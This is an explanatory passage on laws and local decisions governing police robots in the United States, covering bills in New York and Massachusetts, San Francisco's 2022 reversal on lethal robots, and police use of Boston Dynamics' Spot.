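The bill is fifteen lines long and applies only to the city's police. It would bar them from using, or threatening to use, a robot armed with a weapon, which it defines as a device designed to inflict death or serious physical injury. It would also bar them from using any robot, armed or not, in a way substantially likely to cause such harm. The Dallas killing would have broken this second rule even if police argued that plastic explosive is a tool for opening doors and not a weapon.

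The police answered that they had long used robots for hostage negotiations and bomb scares (Morris, 2021, *Bad dog! NYPD kennels its robotic K9 after backlash*). This was no argument against the bill, which would have allowed both uses. It would also have allowed a robot that sprays tear gas, since tear gas is not designed to cause serious injury. Wood regrets that the bill does not ban all robotic force and that it ignores surveillance. The bill lapsed when the council's term ended in December 2021.

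In March 2025, state legislators proposed the Responsible Robotics Act, which Boston Dynamics supports and which is aimed mostly at civilians. It would ban selling, modifying or operating robots and drones fitted with weapons, including stun guns and chemical agents, and set fines of $25,000 to $100,000. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when they see an imminent threat to life. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, called the bill an important step but wanted more done about police surveillance by robot.

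### The Massachusetts bill

Boston Dynamics has put most of its effort into Massachusetts, its home state. Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed a bill there in September 2023 that the company says it helped develop, according to Wessling (2023), in *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots*. The ACLU of Massachusetts also backed the bill, which made it an unusual ally, since it had spent 2019 obtaining records of the state police's lease of Spot, the company's robot dog. The bill died at the end of 2024, and the sponsors tried again. At a hearing in July 2025, Boston Dynamics lawyer Kelly Peterson cited online videos of machine guns on robot dogs and the sale of robots with flamethrowers, as reported by Wessling (2025), in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*.

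Massachusetts *Bill H.5444*, the version that reached the House floor, would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot with a weapon on it. "Robot" includes drones, and "weapon" includes irritants and impact projectiles as well as guns and explosives. A first offender would serve at least 18 months, with no parole or probation before then, and could get five years. A fourth offence would carry 10 to 15 years. The bill would also bar anyone, expressly including officials, from using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

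The definition of a weapon may be too narrow to cover one of Peterson's own examples, a flamethrower robot. It covers devices designed to threaten or injure people, and a company that sells the robot for clearing brush could say it did not design it to do either.

The bill exempts the Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence contractors acting within the scope of a Pentagon contract. The state's attorney general could also grant waivers, including for education and entertainment, so a group like MSCHF would have to apply for one.

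Police could use armed robots to deal with explosives, to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to train for this. They could not use them against people. The office of Michael Day, who led the House debate, described the exemption more loosely, as permission "to respond to imminent threats", in Winchester News' *Rep. Michael S. Day helps pass civil rights and technology bill* (2026). Under that description, the Dallas police's killing of a gunman with a robot in 2016 might have been legal.

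Even the narrower text leaves a gap, as a case in Dixmont, Maine, shows. Police there sent a robot with an explosive charge to the house of a man in a mental health crisis who had been shooting at their armoured vehicle. The blast collapsed the house, though Wood reports that the man survived. Under the Massachusetts bill, police could truthfully say that they were destroying property in the face of an imminent threat, even with a man inside. A condition that the building be empty, or that the blast be unlikely to injure anyone, would close the gap.

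The bill now has fewer rules for ordinary police robots. The draft in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2025) required police to get a warrant before sending any robot onto private property where an officer would need one, and to report every use of any robot to the state each quarter, for annual publication. By May 2026 both duties applied only to robots with a weapon or a disrupter, a device that bomb squads use to break a bomb apart. Day's office still told constituents that the warrant rule covered any drone or robot.

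The change to the warrant rule probably makes little practical difference, because the constitution already limits police searches. Losing the deployment reports is worse. The state police own two Spots, and the October draft would have made public the date, target and purpose of each deployment, details the force refused to give for its first two deployments. The version that passed would require no report when police deploy an unarmed Spot.

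The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The law firm Mintz, in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), thought it had a realistic chance of becoming one of the first comprehensive state laws of its kind. But on 16 July the Massachusetts Legislature's page for *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* still listed it in the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, where the Senate's own version had been since the previous September. Formal sessions ended on 31 July. The legislature can still pass bills in informal sessions until its term ends in January 2027, but a single member's objection can block a bill in those sessions.

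| | New York City, 2021 | New York State, 2025 | Massachusetts House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | City police | Civilians, and police outside the permitted uses | Civilians, and police outside the permitted uses |
| Armed police robots | Banned | Only for explosives, or property under imminent threat | Only for explosives, or property under imminent threat |
| Unarmed robot used to injure | Banned if death or serious injury is likely | No general ban; civilians may not restrain people | No general ban; nobody may restrain people |
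| Military | Not affected | Exempt, with its contractors | Exempt, with its contractors |
| Warrant | No rule | For armed robots, where an officer would need one | For armed robots, where an officer would need one |
| Penalty | None | Fines of $25,000 to $100,000 | At least 18 months in custody; lawsuits |
| Outcome | Lapsed | Not law | Passed the House, not the Senate |

The row on unarmed robots may become more important. The company Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, using drones that can crash into a gunman or spray irritants. A 50 kg legged robot could also badly hurt someone by running into them on a staircase, and a bill that covers only mounted weapons would not apply. EFF wants laws to forbid robots and drones from inflicting any bodily harm, whatever they carry.

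### Elsewhere in the United States and abroad

In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for EFF on 30 November 2026, Guariglia (2026) said that no American laws protect people from police use of armed drones and robots. This is too sweeping for drones. Virginia bars its state and local agencies from deploying armed drones, and North Dakota has barred lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, though less lethal weapons remain legal. But these laws apply to aircraft, and Guariglia's description of state law appears to be right for robots that walk or roll.

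Two other states considered stricter rules than Massachusetts. A Montana bill would have barred everyone, including local police, from putting guns, swords or other weapons on robots. A Rhode Island bill would have stopped police from acquiring robot dogs or drones, even unarmed ones. Neither had passed by March 2025, when Popular Science described them.

State bills would have limited force against federal agencies. The Massachusetts bill exempts only the military by name, but a state can rarely prosecute a federal officer for doing their job. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has already bought a Canadian robot that deploys smoke bombs. There is one federal safeguard, an administrative practice rather than a ban. The Pentagon removes the weapons from any robot it passes to police as surplus, a spokeswoman told Carpenter. It does not control what police attach afterwards.

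International law offers little help for now. The United Nations talks on "killer robots", which prompted Guariglia's article, deal with autonomous weapons in war. They don't cover a police robot whose operator fires by remote control, because it is neither autonomous nor used in war.

California came closest to passing a law. In 2024 both chambers of its legislature unanimously approved Assembly Bill 2681, which was similar to the Massachusetts bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September. According to Mintz, he objected that it would limit useful police work with robots and constrain departments that might need to use force with a robot in some circumstances. A general rule against arming robots, which he opposed, is the one feature that the makers' promises and most of the bills share. California's police remain under an older law, which lets a city's elected representatives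 decide whether to allow armed robots.

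## California's approval law and San Francisco's vote on lethal robots, 2021 to 2026

California's Assembly Bill 481 lets cities and counties set their own limits on armed robots. It requires local police to get their elected representatives' approval for a written policy on military equipment, which includes robots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it three years before he vetoed statewide limits on armed robots. The law led San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, to vote in November 2022 on whether police could kill people with robots. The supervisors voted to allow it but reversed their decision a week later.

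The San Francisco police wanted to be able to put explosives, not guns, on their bomb-squad robots. These robots ran on wheels or tracks rather than legs, and officers drove them by remote control. These facts affect which arguments apply, but they don't settle whether the police should have had this power.

### What Assembly Bill 481 requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), which Newsom signed on 30 September 2021, defines military equipment with a list of 15 categories. The first is "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", which covers drones, bomb-squad robots and any legged robot that an officer drives remotely. The list also includes armoured vehicles, explosive door-breaching tools, tear gas, rubber bullets and large-calibre guns, with a separate category for weaponized vehicles. Anything on the list counts as military equipment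 no matter where the police got it.

A force that wants to use such equipment must first write a *military equipment policy*. The policy lists each item's capabilities, the quantity sought, cost, permitted uses and required training, and explains how the public can complain. The force posts the draft on its website at least 30 days before any public hearing. Its governing body then votes in an open meeting on whether to adopt the policy as an ordinance. For a city police force, the governing body is usually the city council, and for a sheriff it is the county's board of supervisors.

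The governing body may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy protects the public's safety and civil rights. It must also find that any purchase is reasonably cost-effective, and that the police have followed earlier policies or corrected their breaches.

Every year the force must publish a report on how it used each type of equipment, along with complaints, violations, costs, numbers held and planned purchases. Within 30 days of publishing the report, it must hold a public meeting to discuss it. The governing body must then review the ordinance and vote on whether to renew it, at least once a year. If a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, the governing body must withdraw approval or change the policy.

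California's law goes well beyond New York's, which requires no outside approval, by giving the decision to elected officials. State agencies, however, only have to write a policy, publish it and send the governor a copy.

The police write the first draft of the policy and the first inventory of equipment, which gives them some control over what the elected body sees. San Francisco's police initially left out 608 semi-automatic assault rifles, 64 machine guns and 15 submachine guns, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They added the guns after Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who led the negotiations, objected, but then removed 375 of the rifles, saying they were standard issue. The law exempts standard-issue weapons below .50 calibre, so the dispute was over whether the rifles were standard issue. Allyssa Victory, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, said that regular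 officers do not walk around with assault rifles.

### From silence to a "deadly force option"

San Francisco's police listed 17 robots of seven models, and 12 of the robots worked. The largest working model for which the department gives a price, the Remotec F5A, cost about $268,000 in 2012. It climbs stairs, and its arm can lift more than 39 kg. Mission Local reported that Dallas police used the same model to kill a gunman with explosives in 2016. The cheapest, the ThrowBot, cost $9,840 and is a camera on wheels that officers throw into a room. A police spokesman said that officers had never used any of the robots to attack anyone.

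The policy that the police submitted in May 2022 did not mention the use of force by robots. Under a law like New York's, it might have stayed that way. But San Francisco's supervisors had to approve a list of permitted uses, and Peskin, who chaired the board's Rules Committee, noticed the omission and added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person."

A week later, the police had crossed out his sentence in red and replaced it with nearly the opposite. Their version allowed robots as a "deadly force option" when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". This is poorly written, since a risk cannot outweigh a police tactic. The police presumably meant that nothing else would work, but the sentence did not require them to try other options first or specify who had to give permission.

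Peskin accepted it, telling Mission Local that the department had persuaded him that lethal force could sometimes be the only option. His committee, which also included Rafael Mandelman and Connie Chan, recommended the policy unanimously on 14 November.

If Peskin had not raised the subject, the policy's omission of lethal force would have been a poor safeguard against it. The law forbids police to use equipment for purposes that the governing body has not approved, so on a strict reading a policy that leaves out lethal force rules it out. However, the draft also allowed robots in "critical incidents" and "exigent circumstances", which could cover almost any emergency. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, was following how police across California were carrying out the law. She understood that most policies did not mention robots, and suspected that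 most left room for robots to use force.

San Francisco's police acknowledged that their policies had never addressed the use of force by robots. As of December 2022, San Francisco and Oakland were the only cities to have discussed lethal robots under the new law, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022).

### The vote of 29 November 2022

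The full board debated the policy for more than two hours, according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022). Supervisor Hillary Ronen first moved to change the policy and lost 5 to 6. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022) do not give the wording of her proposal. Peskin had seconded it but withdrew before the vote.

Peskin then proposed his own amendment, which the board split into two at Ronen's request. The first part, which passed by 9 votes to 2, replaced the phrase about outweighing other options. It let officers use a robot to kill only if they could not stop the threat after using other kinds of force or de-escalation, or if they had evaluated those alternatives and concluded that they would not work. The second part, which passed unanimously, allowed only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations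 and the deputy chief of special operations to authorise such use. The board then passed the whole ordinance by 8 votes to 3, with Ronen, Dean Preston and Shamann Walton, the board's president, voting against.

The amendment was an improvement, mainly because it named who would be responsible. Its test for lethal force was looser than it sounded, because police could meet it by considering alternatives without trying them. The Dallas police would probably have met it, since their SWAT team had considered other options before choosing the bomb.

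The next day, the San Francisco Police Department said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no armed robots and no plans to fit any with a firearm. It said that in extreme circumstances a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building where a violent or armed person was hiding. The charge would "incapacitate or disorient" the person and might kill them. The department's force policy classified such a charge as an intermediate option, or as a more serious one if it killed or seriously injured someone.

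This description does not distinguish between using explosives to open a wall, which can be done with nobody nearby, and using them to disable a person, which requires a charge close to that person. The classification also depends on the result, which officers cannot know when they decide to use the charge. The police apparently had no detailed plan. A spokesman told Mission Local that nothing specific was in place because such operations would be "rare and exceptional".

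### What each side argued

Police Chief William Scott argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that his officers needed a last resort to save lives. During the debate, the police mentioned the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which a gunman fired on a concert crowd from a hotel window. Tim Redmond replied in 48 Hills' *Supes approve killer robots, 8-3* that a robot would have been useless there because the gunman was so high up.

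Redmond's objection is right about Las Vegas, though height is only part of the reason. A stair-climbing robot can reach a high floor, but police have only minutes to stop a man shooting into a crowd, and a bomb squad needs longer than that to bring a robot, prepare a charge and drive it to the right door. An armed robot is more useful in a siege, but a trapped gunman is usually less of a danger to the public unless he can still hit people nearby, as in Dallas, or is holding hostages, whom an explosive might kill.

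According to The Robot Report, supporters also argued that armed robots could reduce killings, because officers often use deadly force out of fear for their own lives and a robot removes that fear. A robot that carries only a camera removes that fear equally well.

One opponent, Tifanei Moyer, a lawyer who worked on police misconduct, said the city was debating whether police could use robots "to execute citizens without a trial, jury, or judge". Her objection applies equally to an officer with a rifle, and the law allows police to kill without a trial to prevent an imminent death.

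Tu saw a big difference between hurting someone in front of you and hurting someone "via a video screen". The ACLU made a similar but more practical point in its advice on police robots. An operator who relies on a robot's cameras knows less about the surroundings than an officer in the room, and so is more likely to use force wrongly or on the wrong person. This objection is especially strong for explosives, because a blast also hits anyone the camera has missed.

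Others objected that the police could not be trusted with another lethal tool. In San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*, Yoel Haile of the ACLU of Northern California said the policy would have exposed Black and Brown people to more danger and death. Redmond thought requiring senior officers' approval would not help much, because he believed they had authorised and defended many unacceptable killings. Preston wanted the city to reduce police use of force instead of adding new ways to kill.

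San Francisco's police had owned such robots for more than a decade without using one against a person. This gives both sides some support, since it suggests that the police were restrained but also that they had little need for the power they were asking for.

### The reversal

Criticism also came from well beyond the city. On the day of the first vote, the board received a letter from the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group in Virginia, titled *San Francisco Police Department’s Proposed Use of Equipment Policy* (2022). On Monday 5 December, the three supervisors who had voted against the policy joined protesters outside City Hall. The Associated Press counted dozens of people, while supporters of the ban counted more than 100 in *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*.

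Critics also asked whether the first vote had met the state's transparency requirements, and Preston told his colleagues that the public had not had enough time to raise its concerns. The law gives the public at least 30 days to read a draft, but it does not specify whether rewriting the draft restarts that period. If rewriting does not restart it, police could post a harmless draft and add the controversial part later. The lethal-force wording entered the policy while it was already in committee, and most of the country heard about it only a few days before the vote or after it.

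The supervisors could not shelve the whole policy while they argued about robots. For equipment that police already owned, the law gives the governing body 180 days from submission to approve a policy. If it misses the deadline, police must stop using the equipment until it approves one. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023) dates the submission to May 2022, so the 180 days ran out by 27 November at the latest, two days before the first vote. Read literally, the law already barred the police from using their bomb robots and armoured vehicle.

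When the board met on 6 December, it therefore tried to pass everything except the part on lethal force. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022), Peskin first moved to delete the previous week's amendment without replacing it, and the motion passed 6 to 5. But the ordinance approved the police's own policy subject to that amendment, so deleting it alone would probably have brought back the police's original wording, which had a looser test and no limit on who could give permission. Ronen and Walton, who both opposed lethal robots, voted against the deletion. Ronen then moved to cancel the vote, and all 11 supervisors agreed.

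Peskin tried again, this time replacing the amendment with a sentence stating that robots "will not be used as a deadly force option". This passed by 8 votes to 3, with Matt Dorsey, Mandelman and Catherine Stefani opposed. The board then approved the equipment policy, including the ban, by 11 votes to none. Accounts of the reversal give both figures.

| Date | Motion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
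| 29 November | Ronen's changes to the policy | 5 | 6 |
| 29 November | Police must use or evaluate alternatives first | 9 | 2 |
| 29 November | Only three senior officers may authorise lethal force | 11 | 0 |
| 29 November | Pass the ordinance, allowing lethal force | 8 | 3 |
| 6 December | Delete the amendment and add nothing (later cancelled) | 6 | 5 |
| 6 December | Replace the amendment with a ban | 8 | 3 |
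| 6 December | Pass the ordinance, including the ban | 11 | 0 |
| 13 December | Final passage | 10 | 1 |

Supervisors Chan, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar, Peskin and Ahsha Safai changed sides between the two meetings. Mar's stated reason was that police elsewhere might treat San Francisco's decision as a precedent, which made him "increasingly uncomfortable", according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Chan, Mar and Melgar had already backed Ronen's failed changes on 29 November, so their positions changed less than the headlines suggested.

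Some supervisors argued that nothing of substance had changed in a week, and the police's plans and robots were indeed the same. But the law assumes that public opinion should count in these decisions, and the supervisors had learned a good deal about it that week.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) in a final vote on 13 December, with only Dorsey opposed. Mayor London Breed signed it on 22 December, and it took effect a month later.

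### What the ban leaves open, and Oakland's choice

Peskin first proposed banning any use of force by robots against people, but the supervisors banned only deadly force. San Francisco's police could therefore argue that a robot may carry pepper spray, or even a small charge meant to stun, which they classify as an intermediate option unless it seriously injures someone. That argument would be hard to defend for a charge large enough to disable a person through a wall.

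There is a similar gap for explosives that open doors. The equipment policy lets police use breaching tools against barricaded suspects. One of the listed tools, a disrupter that uses a shotgun shell to fire water at a suspected bomb, attaches to a robot. The policy describes the tools' purpose as breaching doors or devices, but the blast could still injure somebody behind the door.

A few weeks earlier, Oakland's police had taken a policy on lethal robots to the city's civilian police oversight council and acknowledged that in an emergency they could load a robot's disrupter with live shotgun rounds. San Francisco's police also owned disrupters, but their stated plans involved only explosives.

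In October 2022, Oakland's police dropped the wording that would have allowed them to kill with a robot, but said they hoped to pursue the option later. They opted for robots with pepper spray instead, the Associated Press reported, which San Francisco's ban would also seem to allow. The case also shows that opposition can stop a proposal before it reaches an elected council, since police who have to defend it in public may decide that it is not worth the trouble.

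### Los Angeles and its donated Spot

The California law also requires police to get approval before they accept donations of listed equipment. Los Angeles therefore had to vote on the Spot that a private foundation offered its police. The Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department, approved the robot's use on 8 November 2022. The city council accepted the donation by 8 votes to 4 on 23 May 2023.

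Most public speakers at the meeting urged the council to refuse the donation, according to CBS News' *Los Angeles approves $278,000 robot police dog despite "grave concerns"*. The offer would have expired if the council had not accepted it by then. One critic quoted by LAist pointed to the use of such robots at public housing, where Black, Brown and low-income people live.

The Los Angeles police had already accepted some limits on their robot. The department's *“QUGV” Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2023) restricts it to listed situations, including active shooters, hostage-takings, barricaded suspects, suspected explosives, hazardous materials and natural disasters. The department also banned weapons on it. Every use needs the approval of the deputy chief in charge of counter-terrorism and special operations, a much higher rank than New York now requires.

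Council member Katy Yaroslavsky added a requirement for quarterly reports on where and why police used the robot, what happened and what problems arose. The council may also change the rules or suspend the programme, as Gov1's *Robot dog named ‘Spot’ to be donated to LAPD* (2023) reported.

The first publicly known uses were few and fairly ordinary. In August 2023, police had trapped a wounded, armed man in a Koreatown shopping strip. Spot removed two weapons lying near him that an older wheeled robot had been unable to reach, and officers then arrested him, according to *A look at the new high tech policing tools LAPD is using* (Hayes, 2023). This is one of the better pieces of evidence that legs are useful, since officers could compare the two robots in the same place on the same day.

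NBC Los Angeles described two more uses from October to December 2023. In one, the robot watched a man whom police suspected of firing into a neighbour's flat. In the other, officers used it to try to contain a gun while they negotiated with a man on a bus. All three cases involved a gun, and the robot did not use force in any of them. This fits what the department promised, but officers chose and described the cases, so they are not a test of how the robot might go wrong.

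The reports may have become less frequent since. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025), dated 24 September 2025, covers a full financial year, though the department calls it a "bi-annual report" for the council. If it replaced the quarterly reports, council members could learn of a deployment from July 2024 about 14 months later, which is too slow for a council that reserved the power to suspend the programme.

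### San Francisco's reports and the renewal of 2026

San Francisco's ban was still in force in 2026. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted on its website, lists the same seven models and rules out robots as a deadly force option. When the supervisors adopted the policy in December 2022, they also sent a copy of the file, covering only the ground robots, back to the Rules Committee so they could revisit the subject. This seems to have led to no further action. The department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) names only two ordinances that govern the equipment, the one from 2022 and a later one for drones.

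According to that report, officers used ThrowBots seven times in 2025 to find suspects during dangerous operations and searches. They used the other robots only in training. There were no injuries or complaints, and the department's internal audits found no violations. The department still had 17 robots and did not plan to buy more in 2026, except to replace broken ones. By comparison, it reported about 1,122 drone deployments.

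The most surprising figure is the bomb robots' zero deployments. In its equipment policy, the department justifies its bomb-squad tools by saying that police forces receive calls about suspicious packages every day. San Francisco's officers may have dealt with every such package in 2025 without a robot, or the report may have left out some uses. The department must log each deployment, so the supervisors could have asked to see the log.

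Other parts of the report suggest that its authors took figures from older documents:

- The annual cost of the robots is $1,445, exactly the estimate in the equipment policy. That is $85 per robot, for machines whose operators must complete a six-week FBI course. The state law asks for the cost of staff and training too, but the department had told the American Friends Service Committee that its systems could not separate out this work.
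- The number held is 17, "as noted in the approved Equipment Policy", although that policy lists five of the robots as broken.
- The section on submachine guns states that officers did not use them in 2024, in a report on 2025.

The law requires this information for each type of equipment, defined as items with the same model number. San Francisco's report gives a single entry for all seven robot models. This hardly matters for seven uses of a throwable camera, but the same format would make it difficult to track how a more controversial robot was used.

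The police published the report on 22 January 2026 and held public meetings on 9 and 18 February, within the 30 days the law allows. They received no public feedback at either meeting, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a presentation to the Police Commission. People had protested in December 2022 when they learned that the police wanted to use robots to kill, but the police were now reporting the use of cameras on wheels. Small changes will go unnoticed at the yearly meeting unless somebody reads the report.

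On 30 June 2026, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to approve the report and the continued use of the equipment in *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026). Dorsey and Mandelman, who had opposed the ban in 2022, both voted for it. The resolution did not reopen the question of lethal force or change the wording of the policy.

### Which changes need a new vote

Police need new approval whenever they acquire listed equipment, including by lease, loan or donation. They also need it to use equipment they already have "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". The law has no exception for emergencies. The table applies these rules to changes that San Francisco's police might want to make.

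| Change | Is a new vote needed? |
|---|---|
| Buying, leasing or borrowing a legged robot | Yes, since the policy lists no such model |
| Accepting a legged robot as a gift | Yes |
| Deploying a robot in the city jointly with another police force | Yes, unless the board has already approved it |
| Replacing a broken robot with the same model | Unclear; the law covers every acquisition, but Mission Local reported that police could replace existing equipment worth up to $10 million without approval |
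| Using a robot to kill | Yes, and the supervisors would have to repeal the ban |
| Putting pepper spray on a robot they own | Probably, as a new manner of use |
| Letting a robot follow a route without a driver | Probably, once police use the function |

The last row is the most uncertain, and it will matter more as robots gain abilities through software updates. San Francisco's policy describes its robots as remotely controlled, so sending one on patrol without a driver should count as a new manner of use. But as in New York, the duty begins only when a department uses the new ability. A department could install the software, train with it and ask for permission afterwards, or decide that the existing policy already covers it.

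The law covers "remotely piloted" vehicles, so a police force could argue that a robot that steers itself has no pilot and falls outside the definition. That would be perverse, because the robot under less human control would not need a vote. The better reading is that a Spot is remotely piloted as long as an officer can drive it, even when none is doing so. An elected council can also avoid the dispute by adding self-steering robots to the law's coverage itself, because the law lets it add any equipment it thinks needs more oversight.

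The law also excludes "general equipment" that the federal Defense Logistics Agency, which handles the Pentagon's surplus, neither prohibits nor controls. This exclusion overrides the whole list. A police force might avoid the law by claiming that a robot sold mainly to factories is general equipment. Whether the claim held would depend on how the agency classifies such machines.

If a police force breaks these rules, the consequences are mostly political. The law requires a policy to describe any legally enforceable sanctions, but it does not create any itself. Under San Francisco's ordinance, the city accepts no liability for damages if its officers break the rules. If the supervisors learn of a breach, they can refuse to renew approval for the equipment at the next yearly vote.

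## Spread through American police forces, 2022 to 2026

Los Angeles took more than six months to accept a donated Spot, partly because California law requires a public vote on such equipment. Most American cities have no such law, and many police forces have bought legged robots with much less debate. By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, according to Boston Dynamics figures reported in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025).

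The count comes from the manufacturer and covers teams, not robots. Sixty teams is a small number compared with the roughly 18,000 police forces in the United States, but bomb squads often serve a whole region. Seattle's is the only full-time bomb squad in Washington state, according to the Seattle Police Foundation's *Arson Bomb Squad Robot*. Police still account for a small share of the roughly 2,000 Spots in operation worldwide, but a company vice president told Bloomberg that police interest had surged in the previous two years.

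Houston's police had three Spots by then and Las Vegas had one. St. Petersburg in Florida had added a robot in 2022 and Miami-Dade in 2024, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local newspaper. Tampa's police also asked for one.

### Prices and grants

Spot alone costs $75,000 to $100,000, but police rarely buy it without added equipment. The table shows what six forces paid or asked for. The figures for Wichita come from DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, and those for Portland from 1190 KEX's *Robot Dog Joins Metro Explosives Disposal Unit* (2025).

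| Police force | Robots | Price | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts State Police, 2020 and 2022 | 2 | About $250,000 each | State grants |
| Honolulu, by 2021 | 1 | About $150,000 | Federal pandemic relief |
| Portland, Oregon, 2024 | 1 | About $150,000 | Federal urban security grant |
| Tampa | 1 | $213,257 requested | Not stated |
| Wichita, 2026 | 2 | $650,000 together | Not stated |
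| Seattle, 2026 | 1 | $362,000 | Federal port security grant, with a city share |

The Portland and Seattle grants came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps cities prepare for terrorism as well as floods and earthquakes. There is a good case for funding bomb robots this way, because a city may need one only a few times a year and no single council has much reason to pay for protection that also benefits its neighbours.

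Grants also change a council's decision. A $300,000 request from the city budget competes with other uses of the money, but if a federal agency offers to pay most of the bill, refusing the robot mainly means losing the grant. Los Angeles's council faced a similar choice with a private donor, but it at least had to vote on the robot as a separate item.

Grants also encourage police to describe a robot in terms of the grant's purpose. Gizmodo reported that Honolulu's police used pandemic relief money for theirs and told the city council that it would protect officers by reducing contact with people who had Covid-19. The police still own the robot now that the pandemic is over. Portland's robot went to the explosives unit, but the police also listed incidents involving armed suspects or terrorism among its possible uses. They listed aircraft and public transport too, which tracked robots struggle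 to enter. They ruled out patrols and said the robot was unarmed.

Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, told Bloomberg that the question for a police force is whether a legged robot's extra mobility is worth the cost and complexity. CJTTEC, a centre that evaluates police technology, says legged robots may have trouble moving from one surface to another, such as from dry pavement to sand, and may be slower than other robots over open ground. It adds that a robot designed only for bomb disposal may be better at that task.

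Whether a robot is worth its price depends heavily on how often police use it, and few forces publish that. Boston Dynamics has said that Houston's police had used Spot more than 250 times. If each of Houston's three robots cost what Massachusetts paid for one, and if the 250 uses exclude training, each use would have cost about $3,000 before repairs and staff time. That seems reasonable for a siege but expensive for inspecting an abandoned suitcase.

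### Three incidents

In St. Petersburg in 2022, a man crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son. Police sent Spot to watch him and see whether he was armed, according to Governing's version of a Bloomberg article. This is about the simplest thing a police robot can do, and it spares an officer from approaching the man to check for a gun.

In March 2024, a man in Hyannis held his mother hostage during a standoff with police. Spot searched the main floors of the house before it found the man in the basement with a rifle, according to DroneXL. He shot the robot three times. Police then used tear gas and arrested him.

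DroneXL concluded that the robot "took the bullets so a trooper didn't have to", and Boston Dynamics called the case a great example of how its robots can save lives. A state police spokesman told Police Magazine that Spot had helped them reach a peaceful outcome without injury. "Peaceful" is generous for a standoff with gunfire and tear gas, but the rest of the claim has real support, because the man was willing to shoot at whatever came down to the basement and the robot went down first.

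Without the robot, he might still not have shot a trooper. The police might have waited or used the tear gas first. He might not have fired at a person, or he might have fired at the robot because a machine had cornered him. The police could also have sent one of the bomb squad's tracked robots, or a throwable camera like those in San Francisco, though the camera cannot open a door or climb back up the stairs. The case is therefore good evidence for sending a robot in first, but weaker evidence for sending a legged one that costs $250,000.

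In 2024, Spot helped assess a chemical waste accident at a middle school in North Andover, also in Massachusetts. The usual objections to police robots hardly apply here because nobody was a suspect, and the work resembled the industrial inspections that other customers buy Spot for. Without Spot, police would probably have relied on a technician in a protective suit or a tracked robot carrying the same sensors.

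In all three incidents the robot carried cameras or sensors into a place where a person would have been at risk. No account describes it injuring anyone. But the accounts come largely from the police and the manufacturer, who have little reason to publicise failures such as a robot getting stuck on a landing or losing its radio link. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay searched for successful uses and found mostly coverage of one St. Petersburg story from 2023. With so few published cases, the same successes can be used to justify many purchases.

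### What a comparison would take

To show that legged robots make standoffs safer, researchers would have to compare standoffs with and without them. If one in ten standoffs ends with somebody injured and a robot would halve that rate, they would need about 435 standoffs with a robot and 435 without. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

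One police force would take many years to collect that many, but 60 teams could do it much sooner if they kept records in the same form. FEMA could make this a condition of its grants. The records would cost little compared with the robots and would let the agency judge whether the robots are worth buying.

Even with good records, a simple comparison would be misleading. Police send robots to the most dangerous calls, so incidents with a robot may end in more injuries even if the robot helps. Forces that buy robots may also be richer or better trained than those that do not. A fairer method would track each force before and after it bought a robot and compare the change with the change in forces that bought one later. It should also record which other tools were available, because most bomb squads need to know how a legged robot compares with the tracked one they already own.

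Public reaction is just as hard to judge from the available cases, since the people who attend public meetings tend to be those who care most. Most speakers at the Los Angeles council meeting in 2023 opposed the robot, while nobody commented at San Francisco's two meetings in 2026.

Two critics quoted in Bloomberg's article expect the robots to have nearly opposite effects on the public. Ryan Calo, the law professor who defended the Dallas police in 2016, thinks that overusing robots will make the police seem less human and damage their ties with communities. Beryl Lipton of EFF worries that people will become too comfortable with the robots, because calling the machine a dog makes "another piece of police technology" seem friendly. Both could be right about different people. Researchers could test Lipton's claim by describing the same incident to two groups, calling the machine a "robot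 dog" for one and a "remote-controlled robot" for the other, and comparing their approval.

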